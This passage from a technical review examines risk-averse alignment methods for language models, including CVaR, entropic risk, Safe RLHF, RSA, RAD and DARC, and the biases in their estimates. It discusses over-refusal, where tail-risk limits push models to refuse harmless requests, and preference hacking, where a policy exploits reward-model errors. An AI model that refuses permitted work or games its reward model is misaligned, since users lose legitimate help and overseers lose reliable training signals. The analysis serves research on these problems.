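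The improvement is real, but the error was already small. If the error is based on ordinary distance in logits, an error of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a distance of 0.01, which changes the odds between responses by about 1%. Bradley-Terry preferences also have no cycles. Horwitz and colleagues also ran experiments on language models, but their setup for the main ones lists extragradient and mirror descent, not the tracker.

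### Avoiding the logarithm

The bias comes from taking the logarithm of a sample average. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Aware Efficient Algorithm for Compositional Entropic Risk Minimization*, avoid this with a dual form that adds a variable ν to the optimisation. For payoffs, the standard identity is

$$U_\lambda(X)=\max_\nu\Big\{\nu+\frac1\lambda\Big(1-\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(\nu-X)}\big]\Big)\Big\}.$$

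The best ν is the entropic value, where the expectation equals 1. For any fixed ν, the expression in braces contains only a plain expectation, so a sample average estimates it without bias. A wrong ν makes the result too low, which errs on the side of caution, and the error shrinks as ν approaches its best value.

The learner has to carry ν over from one batch to the next, because finding the best ν for each batch separately gives the plug-in estimate and its bias. Wei and colleagues' method, SCENT, updates ν alongside the model. They developed it for problems such as recognising one face among hundreds of thousands, where computing the full average at every step would take too long.

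For the response with rare failures, the dual form replaces the bias with variance. At λ = 10 and the correct ν, a failure has a weight of about 960 in the average, and a success has a weight of 0.04. The estimate is right on average, but nearly all of it comes from one sample in a thousand. The theoretical bounds show the same difficulty. *LongTails* (2026), which compares results for this type of problem, reports that the number of samples SCENT needs includes a factor of e^Δ, where Δ is the range of the exponents. When payoffs are win rates, Δ is λ, so the factor is about 150 at λ = 5 and 22,000 at λ = 10.

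An older approach keeps a running estimate of the average inside the logarithm. Chen, Sun and Yin (2020), in *Solving Stochastic Compositional Optimization is Nearly as Easy as Solving Stochastic Optimization*, add a correction for changes in the model between steps. They prove that, with a fixed batch size, this converges as fast as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) instead increases the batch size in a portfolio experiment, using k samples at step k, so the bias shrinks as training proceeds. Its 500 steps use about 125,000 samples, which are easy to get by simulating investments but hard to get if each one is a generated response that a judge has to score.

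Another problem with using the bias tracker and ν for language models is that both need a separate number for each response. A model seldom writes the same long response twice, so there is usually no earlier value to update. A developer could train a network to predict ν from the prompt and response, much as PPO's critic predicts rewards, but the network's errors would affect the risk estimate.

### Is the CVaR estimate unbiased?

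Horwitz and colleagues correctly say that CVaR avoids the problem when the threshold z is fixed, because the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula is then a plain average. But they also claim that the estimate stays unbiased when training fits z, and their convergence results use a bias of exactly zero. In a footnote to the proof, they concede that a fitted threshold has a bias of order 1/m in finite samples.

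The bias is upwards, as it is for entropic risk. The formula takes the maximum over z, and maximising over one batch also fits the sampling noise in that batch. For B with eight sampled opponents and α = 0.25, the estimate averages the two worst payoffs. It is too high whenever the batch contains fewer than two difficult opponents, and the average bias is 0.016, about the same as for entropic risk at λ = 5.

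At α = 0.5 the bias is 0.109. Exactly half of B's opponents are difficult, so the tail includes easy wins whenever a batch has fewer than four difficult opponents. At this α the bias falls only as 1/√m, not at the footnote's 1/m rate, which assumes a smooth distribution.

The claim holds in the limit if the learner carries z over between batches and z converges to the right value, but the same is true of ν for entropic risk. Whether the estimate is biased therefore depends more on how the learner fits the extra variable than on which risk measure the developer chooses. Actuaries have long known about the bias in CVaR-type estimates, and Sadana and colleagues cite work from 2007 that corrected it by resampling.

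### Risk over labels or over probabilities

A fixed dataset usually records one yes/no label for each pair of responses, and applying the entropic formula directly to those labels estimates the wrong quantity. Response A from the earlier example wins 60% of the time against every opponent, so its entropic value at λ = 5 is 0.60. Applying the formula to its individual wins and losses gives 0.18, because this treats ordinary disagreement between judges as risk. Collecting more pairs only brings the estimate closer to 0.18, but collecting more labels for each pair helps because the share of judges who prefer the response is then closer to the true probability.

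| Labels per pair | Entropic value of the observed shares, λ = 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 25 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.59 |

Estimated risk is too high when each pair has too few labels, and too low when a response is compared with too few opponents. These errors have separate causes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

Most developers can't afford 25 labels per pair. They can instead train a preference model on the whole dataset and apply the risk measure to its predicted probabilities. The estimate then depends on how well the model captures differences between opponents. A model can predict average win rates accurately and still understate the risk. If it predicts that B wins 60% of the time against every opponent, B's average is correct, but B's entropic value becomes 0.60 instead of 0.335.

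### How much data the bounds require

Horwitz and colleagues prove a bound on how far the equilibrium computed from n recorded comparisons can be from the true one. For entropic risk, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi_n)\;\le\; K\,\frac{e^{4\lambda}\,\log(|\mathcal Y|/\delta)}{\mu^2\,n},$$

where K is a constant, |𝒴| is the number of possible responses, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and μ = β − 2λ̄ is the margin by which the game satisfies the monotonicity condition.

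The 1/n rate builds on a risk-neutral result in *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026). Its algorithm fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the KL-regularised game as if the fitted payoffs were correct. Earlier bounds for such games fell only as 1/√n. The improvement comes from the KL penalty, which makes the best reply change smoothly with the payoffs. A payoff error of size ε changes the logits by about ε/β, and the loss is proportional to the square of that change. Payoff errors shrink as 1/√n, so the loss shrinks as 1/n. The policy's probabilities still converge at 1/√n, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance.

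With risk aversion, the factor e^{4λ} soon outweighs the better rate. The last column assumes four possible responses, δ = 5%, μ = 0.1 and K = 1.

| λ | e^{4λ} | Comparisons needed to bring the bound down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 24,000 |
| 5 | 490 million | 200 billion |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10²⁰ |

At λ = 5 and λ = 10, the values that Horwitz and colleagues used in their experiments, the bound gives no useful guarantee for any dataset that could exist. The number of samples needed must grow with λ, because an event with probability e^{−λ} already matters at risk aversion λ, and seeing one takes about e^λ samples, or about 150 at λ = 5. But that is far fewer than the bound requires, so the bound is probably very loose.

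The general form of the theorem suggests a smaller factor, the square of the most by which the adversary can multiply an outcome's probability. For entropic risk this multiplier is at most e^λ, which would give e^{2λ}, or about 22,000 at λ = 5. However, Horwitz and colleagues state the theorem for coherent risk measures, and entropic risk isn't one. For CVaR, which is coherent, the factor is 1/α², or 16 at α = 0.25.

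The theorem also includes no constant for how well the dataset covers the possible responses, and n alone can't make up for that. A million comparisons between responses A and B don't show how either would do against C. Zhang, Chen and Jiang assume *unilateral coverage*, which means the data must cover the equilibrium policy playing against every policy the other player might switch to. They cite a proof that this is necessary for learning two-player zero-sum games from fixed data. For a language model, unilateral coverage requires comparisons with every response the reference policy could give, and no dataset comes close to providing them.

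### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

Risk aversion over opponents doesn't protect against gaps in the data. If a preference model was trained without any responses like C and predicts that C beats every opponent 90% of the time, C's entropic value is 0.9 for every λ. This holds even if the prediction is badly wrong, because the risk measure only penalises variation across opponents.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) address this kind of uncertainty in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*. They point out that a KL penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, not on whether the preference model is reliable where the policy ends up. A weak penalty lets the policy exploit the model's errors, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this can also block changes that the data support. A pessimistic method instead evaluates each policy under the least favourable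 preferences consistent with the data.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses an earlier version of this idea, taking the worst case over both the preferences and the opponent's policy. Gupta and colleagues show that this can fail when the data lack some comparisons. Suppose that in the dataset A beats B 90% of the time, and neither is compared with C. Unless preferences are assumed to follow a rule such as transitivity, C might beat both every time. The worst case for both A and B is then an opponent who always answers C, so the method doesn't rank A above B, even though A is the better choice.

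Gupta and colleagues restrict the opponent to responses that the data cover. A now does better than B, and C is still a poor choice for the policy because its own wins are uncertain. Their algorithm, P3O, trains the policy against a preference model that shifts towards judgements unfavourable to the policy, while a penalty keeps the preference model consistent with the recorded labels. A simpler version, PRPO, uses a reward model instead of a preference model.

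They tested both methods on summarisation and on training a helpful assistant, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. Both had higher win rates against the reference policy than DPO and REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, even when those baselines were tuned to avoid exploiting the reward model. Quality also stayed high with further training. A Nash method without pessimism matched them on the assistant task, but its responses were much longer and more idiosyncratic.

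Pessimism would not replace risk aversion, however, because more data reduces it, while risk aversion remains however much the developer knows. If the data establish B's win rates beyond doubt, a pessimistic method values B at its average of 0.6. A developer worried about both uncertainty and risk could apply a risk measure to the least favourable preferences that fit the data. But Gupta and colleagues note that pessimism breaks the symmetry between the players, so one policy could no longer simply train against itself, as it can in risk-averse games.

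## What does controlling rare harms cost in helpfulness?

A single reward combines how useful an answer is with how harmful it is, so a very useful answer can score well despite some harm. Other methods measure the two separately and maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. A stricter limit on rare harms may reduce helpfulness, most likely by making the model refuse harmless requests. The published experiments suggest that the loss is small, but few test for such refusals.

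### A limit on average harm

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the usual starting point. Annotators compare responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The first set of labels trains a reward model r, and the second trains a cost model c, which gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. Tuning then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c]\le d.$$

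Training subtracts a penalty w(E[c] − d) from the objective, where E[c] is the average harm and d is the limit the developer sets. It raises the weight w while average harm is above d and lowers w when it is below. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess how much helpfulness one unit of harm is worth.

Because the limit applies to the average cost, mild answers can offset severe ones. Suppose the limit is 0, an ordinary answer has a cost of −1 and a dangerous one has a cost of 40. The policy can then give dangerous answers up to 2.4% of the time. If training lowers the cost of ordinary answers to −2, that share can rise to 4.8%, so extra caution on harmless requests, such as those for bread recipes, would allow more dangerous answers elsewhere.

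For a cost, CVaR is the average over the *highest* fraction α of outcomes. A CVaR limit of 0 with α = 0.05 cuts the allowance from 2.4% to 0.12%. Outcomes inside the tail can still partly offset each other, so milder ordinary answers would double the allowance to 0.24%.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object to Safe RLHF because it gives no guarantee about the tail of the cost distribution. Some of them had earlier developed HC-RLHF, a variant that requires high confidence that the average cost is below the limit. This guards against an unrepresentative sample, but low costs on most responses can still offset high costs on a few.

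### Helpfulness first, then safety

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, bring the nested risk measures of Ra-DPO into this setting. Their method, RSA, applies CVaR or entropic risk at every token, to both the reward and the cost. With Q_r and Q_c for the resulting values of a token z after the text s, the best policy for a fixed w is

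$$\pi^*(z\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,z)-w\,Q_c(s,z)}{(1+w)\beta}\right).$$

The exponential splits into a factor for reward and a factor for cost, so training can proceed in two steps:

1. Tune the reference policy on the helpfulness labels.
2. Tune the resulting model on the harmlessness labels, with the model from step 1 as the new reference.

Both steps use a DPO-style loss, so RSA needs no reward model or cost model. With exact optimisation the order wouldn't matter, because the two factors multiply. With real data the second step can undo part of the first, so putting safety last favours safety. A variant, RSA(P), uses a deliberately large w in step 2 and then averages the weights of the two models, which lets the developer choose the mixture after training.

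The paper's formula for step 2 is missing the minus sign in front of the cost, which would make harmful tokens more likely. The loss still trains the model in the right direction if the safer response is treated as the preferred one.

A larger concern is that, as in Ra-DPO, the risk measure in the loss limits drift rather than harm. In RSA, this is drift from the helpful model of step 1. The labels record only which response is safer, so a pair involving bomb instructions counts no more than one involving a rude remark. Any claim that RSA suppresses rare, severe harms has to rest on its experiments.

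Zhang and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared RSA with DPO, Ra-DPO, three published Safe RLHF models, and SACPO, which follows the same two steps as RSA but without a risk measure. DeepSeek-R1 judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 adversarial ones. In their charts, RSA has a better combination of helpfulness and safety win rates than Safe RLHF or SACPO, and its safety scores vary less.

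These test sets are small, so the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 4.4 percentage points with 129 prompts and 5.5 with 83. A failure that occurs once in a thousand answers has an 8% chance of appearing in 83 answers, so the results concern ordinary safety failures more than rare ones.

One baseline may also have been poorly trained. In the published samples, the weight-averaged version of SACPO often fails to stop. It ends one answer by repeating hashtags and another by repeating the same grammar exercise. A judge would mark such answers down for reasons unrelated to risk.

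### Comparing whole distributions of harm

Chittepu and colleagues replace the limit on average cost with a comparison between two cost distributions. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), sorts the costs of the reference policy's responses from lowest to highest, does the same for the tuned policy, and compares the two lists rank by rank. If the tuned policy's cost is no higher at any rank, its cost distribution is at least as good in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. This implies that its average cost, CVaR and worst-case cost are no higher either.

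Two lists often cross, so RAD uses a softer requirement. With Q(q) for the cost at quantile q, where q = 1 is the worst, it asks that

$$\int_0^1 \varphi(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa .$$

In the basic version, every weight φ(q) is 1. Because of the maximum with zero, the integral adds up the improvements and ignores every rank at which the tuned policy is worse. The table shows what this allows with four equally likely responses.

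| Policy | Costs | Average cost | Improvement, equal weights | Improvement, all weight on the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −10, −5, 5, 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Safer at every rank | −20, −15, −5, 0 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| More extreme | −50, −5, 5, 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The last policy meets the basic requirement for κ = 10, although its average cost is no better than the reference's and its worst cost is five times as high. With equal weights, RAD's requirement is looser than the corresponding Safe RLHF limit. The fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, which RAD ignores, so any policy that lowers the average by 10 satisfies RAD, but a policy can satisfy RAD without lowering the average by 10. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee depends on the deteriorations vanishing, which they expect to happen as training converges, but the requirement does not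 enforce this.

Giving more weight to the worst quantiles reduces the problem. It also connects RAD to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of sorted outcomes.

| Weight φ(q) | Resulting measure of cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | Average |
| 1/α on the worst fraction α, 0 elsewhere | CVaR |
| 2q | Linear |
| 3q² | Power |
| 3e^{3q}/(e³ − 1) | Exponential, with the worst quantile counting 20 times as much as the best |

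The exponential version resembles entropic risk, but its weights depend on a response's rank, whereas entropic weights depend on the size of the payoff.

#### The transport calculation

RAD computes the integral as an optimal transport problem, finding the way to turn the tuned policy's cost distribution into the reference's with the smallest total penalty. Moving a unit of probability from a tuned-policy cost x to a reference cost y incurs a penalty of max(y − x, 0). With equal weights, pairing the two sorted lists of costs rank by rank minimises the total penalty, and this minimum equals the integral.

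The best plan can jump when two responses swap ranks, which makes it awkward to differentiate. RAD therefore subtracts χH(P) from the price, where H(P) is the entropy of the transport plan P. This favours plans that spread each response over several partners. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the smoothed plan as follows:

1. Fill a table with exp(−price/χ) for every pair of costs.
2. Rescale each row so that it has the correct total.
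3. Rescale each column in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of totals are right.

The entropy here smooths the matching between two lists of costs. It is unrelated to the entropy of the language model and does not make the model's answers more varied. Since each cost is a single number, sorting the lists would also give the total and, except at ties, its gradient.

RAD's policy update gives each response its reward plus a bonus for every quantile that its cost does not exceed. The exact gradient would divide each quantile's contribution by the density of costs there, but RAD skips this division because the density is hard to estimate. In a thin upper tail, the density is small, so dividing by it would make the contribution much larger. The update therefore gives rare, severe costs less influence than the exact gradient would.

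### Average harm against tail harm

Chittepu and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. They used κ = 10 for RAD and a limit of −10 for Safe RLHF because the reference policy's average cost was about 0. For the table, the reward model from training scored helpfulness, and the cost model from training determined which responses were safe. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs, omitted where they round to zero.

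| Method | Safe responses | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / lose | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 12 / 20 / 68 | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92 ± 5% | 38 / 22 / 40 | Similar |
| RAD, value at risk | 88 ± 10% | 40 / 29 / 32 | Lower |
| RAD, CVaR (worst 10%) | 97% | 29 / 47 / 25 | Lower |
| RAD, linear | 94 ± 3% | 34 / 37 / 29 | Lower |
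| RAD, power | 96 ± 1% | 30 / 49 / 21 | Similar |
| RAD, exponential | 96 ± 1% | 28 / 52 / 20 | Similar |

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD models are safer than both baselines, but the equal-weight version only matches Safe RLHF and the value-at-risk version is slightly less safe. Several versions that weight the whole upper tail improve on Safe RLHF by three or four points. Part of that gain could come from the optimiser, because RAD uses REINFORCE and Safe RLHF uses PPO. The equal-weight version is a better control because it also uses REINFORCE, but its results vary by five points between runs.

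The CVaR version achieved 92% of Safe RLHF's reduction in average cost and a clearly larger reduction for the worst tenth of responses, but it lost some helpfulness. The power and exponential versions had almost the same share of safe responses with no visible loss of helpfulness, perhaps because they also give weight to the other nine tenths of responses.

#### One model for several levels of caution

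The risk-averse RLHF of Chaudhary and colleagues fixes α before training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train one model that takes α as an input, so a developer can choose α when the model is in use. Training pairs each prompt with a value of α drawn from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and maximises the CVaR at that level of the KL-penalised reward over the model's possible responses to that prompt.

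A second network learns to predict the CVaR threshold z from the prompt and α, so the learner has a threshold even for new prompts.

Putting α into the prompt as text gave weak control, and changing the model's weights worked better. The preferred version stores five sets of adjustments to the attention weights, and a small network converts α into a mixture of them. This added 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time.

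The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small model. The table gives CVaR at two levels not used in training, and higher scores are better.

| Task | α at test | Fixed model, α = 0.1 | Fixed model, α = 0.9 | Risk-conditioned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.2 | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Safety | 0.8 | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Toxicity | 0.2 | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| Toxicity | 0.8 | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |
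| Film reviews | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

On the safety and toxicity tasks, greater caution does not lower the measured score, so making caution adjustable brings almost no benefit. At both levels, the difference between the fixed model with α = 0.1 and the conditioned model is well within the variation between runs. At α = 0.8, the fixed model with α = 0.1 even beats the one with α = 0.9, which should have the advantage there.

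Film reviews are the exception. There the cautious model loses 0.10 at α = 0.8. But the standard deviation between runs is about 0.25, and the reported values are hard to reconcile. For the α = 0.9 model, CVaR is 0.69 at α = 0.6 and 0.89 at α = 0.8. If both describe the same responses, the responses between those two levels have an average score of

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.89-0.6\times 0.69}{0.2}=1.49,$$

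although the score is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Separate samples with large errors could explain the discrepancy, but errors that large would also make a difference of 0.10 poor evidence of a trade-off.

The three scores reward low harm, low toxicity and positive sentiment, and none measures helpfulness. A model that politely declined every request could score very well on the first two, so these tests could not have detected a loss of helpfulness. Liu and colleagues also had a separate model, Gemma 4 31B, compare the policies, but on the safety task it judged only safety.

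### Choosing an answer when judges disagree

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model selects an answer without changing the model's weights. The model writes several candidates, and several raters (or a substitute) score each one. DARC then returns the candidate with the highest entropic value over its ratings, instead of the one with the highest average score, which is the usual best-of-K rule.

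For example, four raters score one answer 8, 8, 8 and 8, and another 10, 10, 10 and 4. The averages are 8 and 8.5, so best-of-K picks the second answer. At λ = 1, the second answer's entropic value is 5.4, so DARC picks the first. At λ = 0.1, it is 8.1, so DARC also picks the second.

The DARC-τ variant excludes candidates whose average score exceeds their entropic value by more than τ. The DARC-ε variant takes all candidates within ε of the best entropic value and returns the one with the smallest spread in its scores.

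In the human tests, Zou and colleagues used separate raters for selecting answers and for evaluating them. Disagreement is the standard deviation between raters. The last column is CVaR over prompts, with α = 0.1. The bottom two rows use a model trained with rDPO, a version of DPO for noisy labels.

| Selection rule | Average rating | Disagreement | Worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
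| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| rDPO with best-of-K | 8.17 | 0.69 | 7.20 |
| rDPO with DARC-ε | 8.15 | 0.58 | 7.60 |

Risk aversion appears to raise the average rating here. This is possible because best-of-K chooses the answer with the highest estimated average, which may not have the highest true average. Among many candidates, the answer with the highest estimate is often one whose average has been overestimated, especially if its scores vary widely. Penalising spread avoids some of these mistakes. Zou and colleagues give a similar justification, that the estimated average minus a multiple of the spread is a lower confidence bound on the true average.

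DARC-ε lowers the average reward-model score, which best-of-K maximises. With Llama-3.1-8B, the score falls from 4.53 to 4.46 on MT-Bench and from 4.52 to 4.38 on AlpacaEval. With the rDPO model, the average human rating hardly changes, while the rating on the worst tenth of prompts rises by 0.40. This apparent gain without a loss in helpfulness therefore depends on how unreliable the original selection was.

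Most of the benefit comes from contested prompts. In the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement, DARC-ε raised ratings by 0.13 and tied with best-of-K 80% of the time. In the fifth with the most disagreement, it raised ratings by 1.04. For the contested prompts, the paper reports a combined score, the average rating minus twice the disagreement. The printed scores are 7.34 for DARC-ε and 7.00 for plain DARC, but recomputing them from the other columns gives 7.04 and 6.70. DARC-ε still leads the selection rules that use the original model.

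Developers rarely have several human ratings for every candidate answer, so DARC instead rewords each answer several times and measures how much a reward model's score changes. Sixteen rewordings add about 3% to the response time. This method identifies contested prompts fairly well. Of the 100 prompts it ranked most contested, 64 were also among the 100 that humans disagreed on most, compared with 20 expected by chance. Its rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.65, which fell to 0.41 after Zou and colleagues controlled for average reward and answer length. Some of what it detects is the reward model's sensitivity to wording, which may have little to do with people's values.

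### Refusals of harmless requests

Refusals get a low cost on any prompt, so they rarely enter the harmful tail. A helpful answer to an innocent question, such as how to kill a computer process, can enter it if the cost model wrongly scores the answer as harmful. Tail measures are especially sensitive to these false positives. Suppose harmless answers normally cost −1, but the cost model wrongly gives 1% of them a cost of 40. Their average cost rises by about 0.4, while their CVaR at α = 0.05 rises by 8.2. A tail limit therefore pushes the language model much more strongly than a limit on average cost towards refusing anything that looks dangerous.

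The loss would barely change an overall helpfulness score. If 2% of requests look dangerous but are harmless, and the model starts refusing half of them, 1% of all requests get a worse answer. The RSA test used 129 ordinary prompts, too few to detect a change of that size. The RAD comparison used BeaverTails prompts, on which the starting model gave unsafe answers 45% of the time, so its helpfulness score is little evidence of how the model handles harmless requests. A proper test would use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It would need roughly 430 such prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 10%.

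The closest evidence is RSA's results on R-Judge, a benchmark of recorded multi-turn interactions. Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on the records with injection attacks, which are planted instructions meant to redirect a model. The reported percentages match a test with 200 unsafe and 214 safe records, so we can add a final row for a model that flags every record. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

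| Model | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 64.0% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% | 62.5% |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 72.5% | 36.4% | 60.3% |
| RSA, entropic | 91.0% | 30.8% | 68.7% |
| RSA, CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% | 68.8% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 0% | 65.1% |

SACPO has a higher F1 than the untuned model, but much of the gain comes from flagging more records, and flagging every record would score higher still. The entropic version of RSA also raises more false alarms than the untuned model. Only the CVaR version detects harm better than the untuned model and also raises fewer false alarms, although it still flags half of the safe records. This is encouraging evidence that a model can become more cautious about harm without raising more false alarms. But the task is to judge recorded interactions, and a model that does this well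 might still refuse harmless requests.

A model can also be unhelpful without refusing. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence that subtly belittles someone's intelligence, one Safe RLHF model replied, "It's important to stay informed on current events." This reply ignores the request, but a count of refusals would not include it.

### Variety, and whose worst case counts

Aversion to disagreement favours answers that nobody dislikes. This is useful for medical advice, where consistency matters, but may produce bland answers on questions of humour, style or politics. DARC-ε explicitly returns the least controversial of the good candidates. The main results of these four papers include no measure of variety, so they could not have shown a loss of variety. A simple check would be to generate many answers to each prompt and measure their overlap, as Tang and colleagues did for self-play.

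The methods also protect against different worst cases. RSA measures risk over tokens, and risk-conditioned tuning targets the worst responses to each prompt. RAD pools responses to all prompts, so the most dangerous topics can fill the tail. If a tenth of responses concern weapons and have a cost of 20, CVaR over the worst 10% gives no weight to a smaller group about self-harm with a cost of 10. Separate limits for each topic would protect against both, but would need more data and could reduce helpfulness further.

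A minority's objections can disappear even earlier, when a cost model combines the annotators' labels into one number. DARC keeps the individual ratings when it selects an answer, but its tail score averages them within each prompt before the worst prompts are identified. An answer that nine people rate 9 and one person rates 1 averages 8.2, which is above DARC-ε's overall average, so it would count as a success in the tail score.
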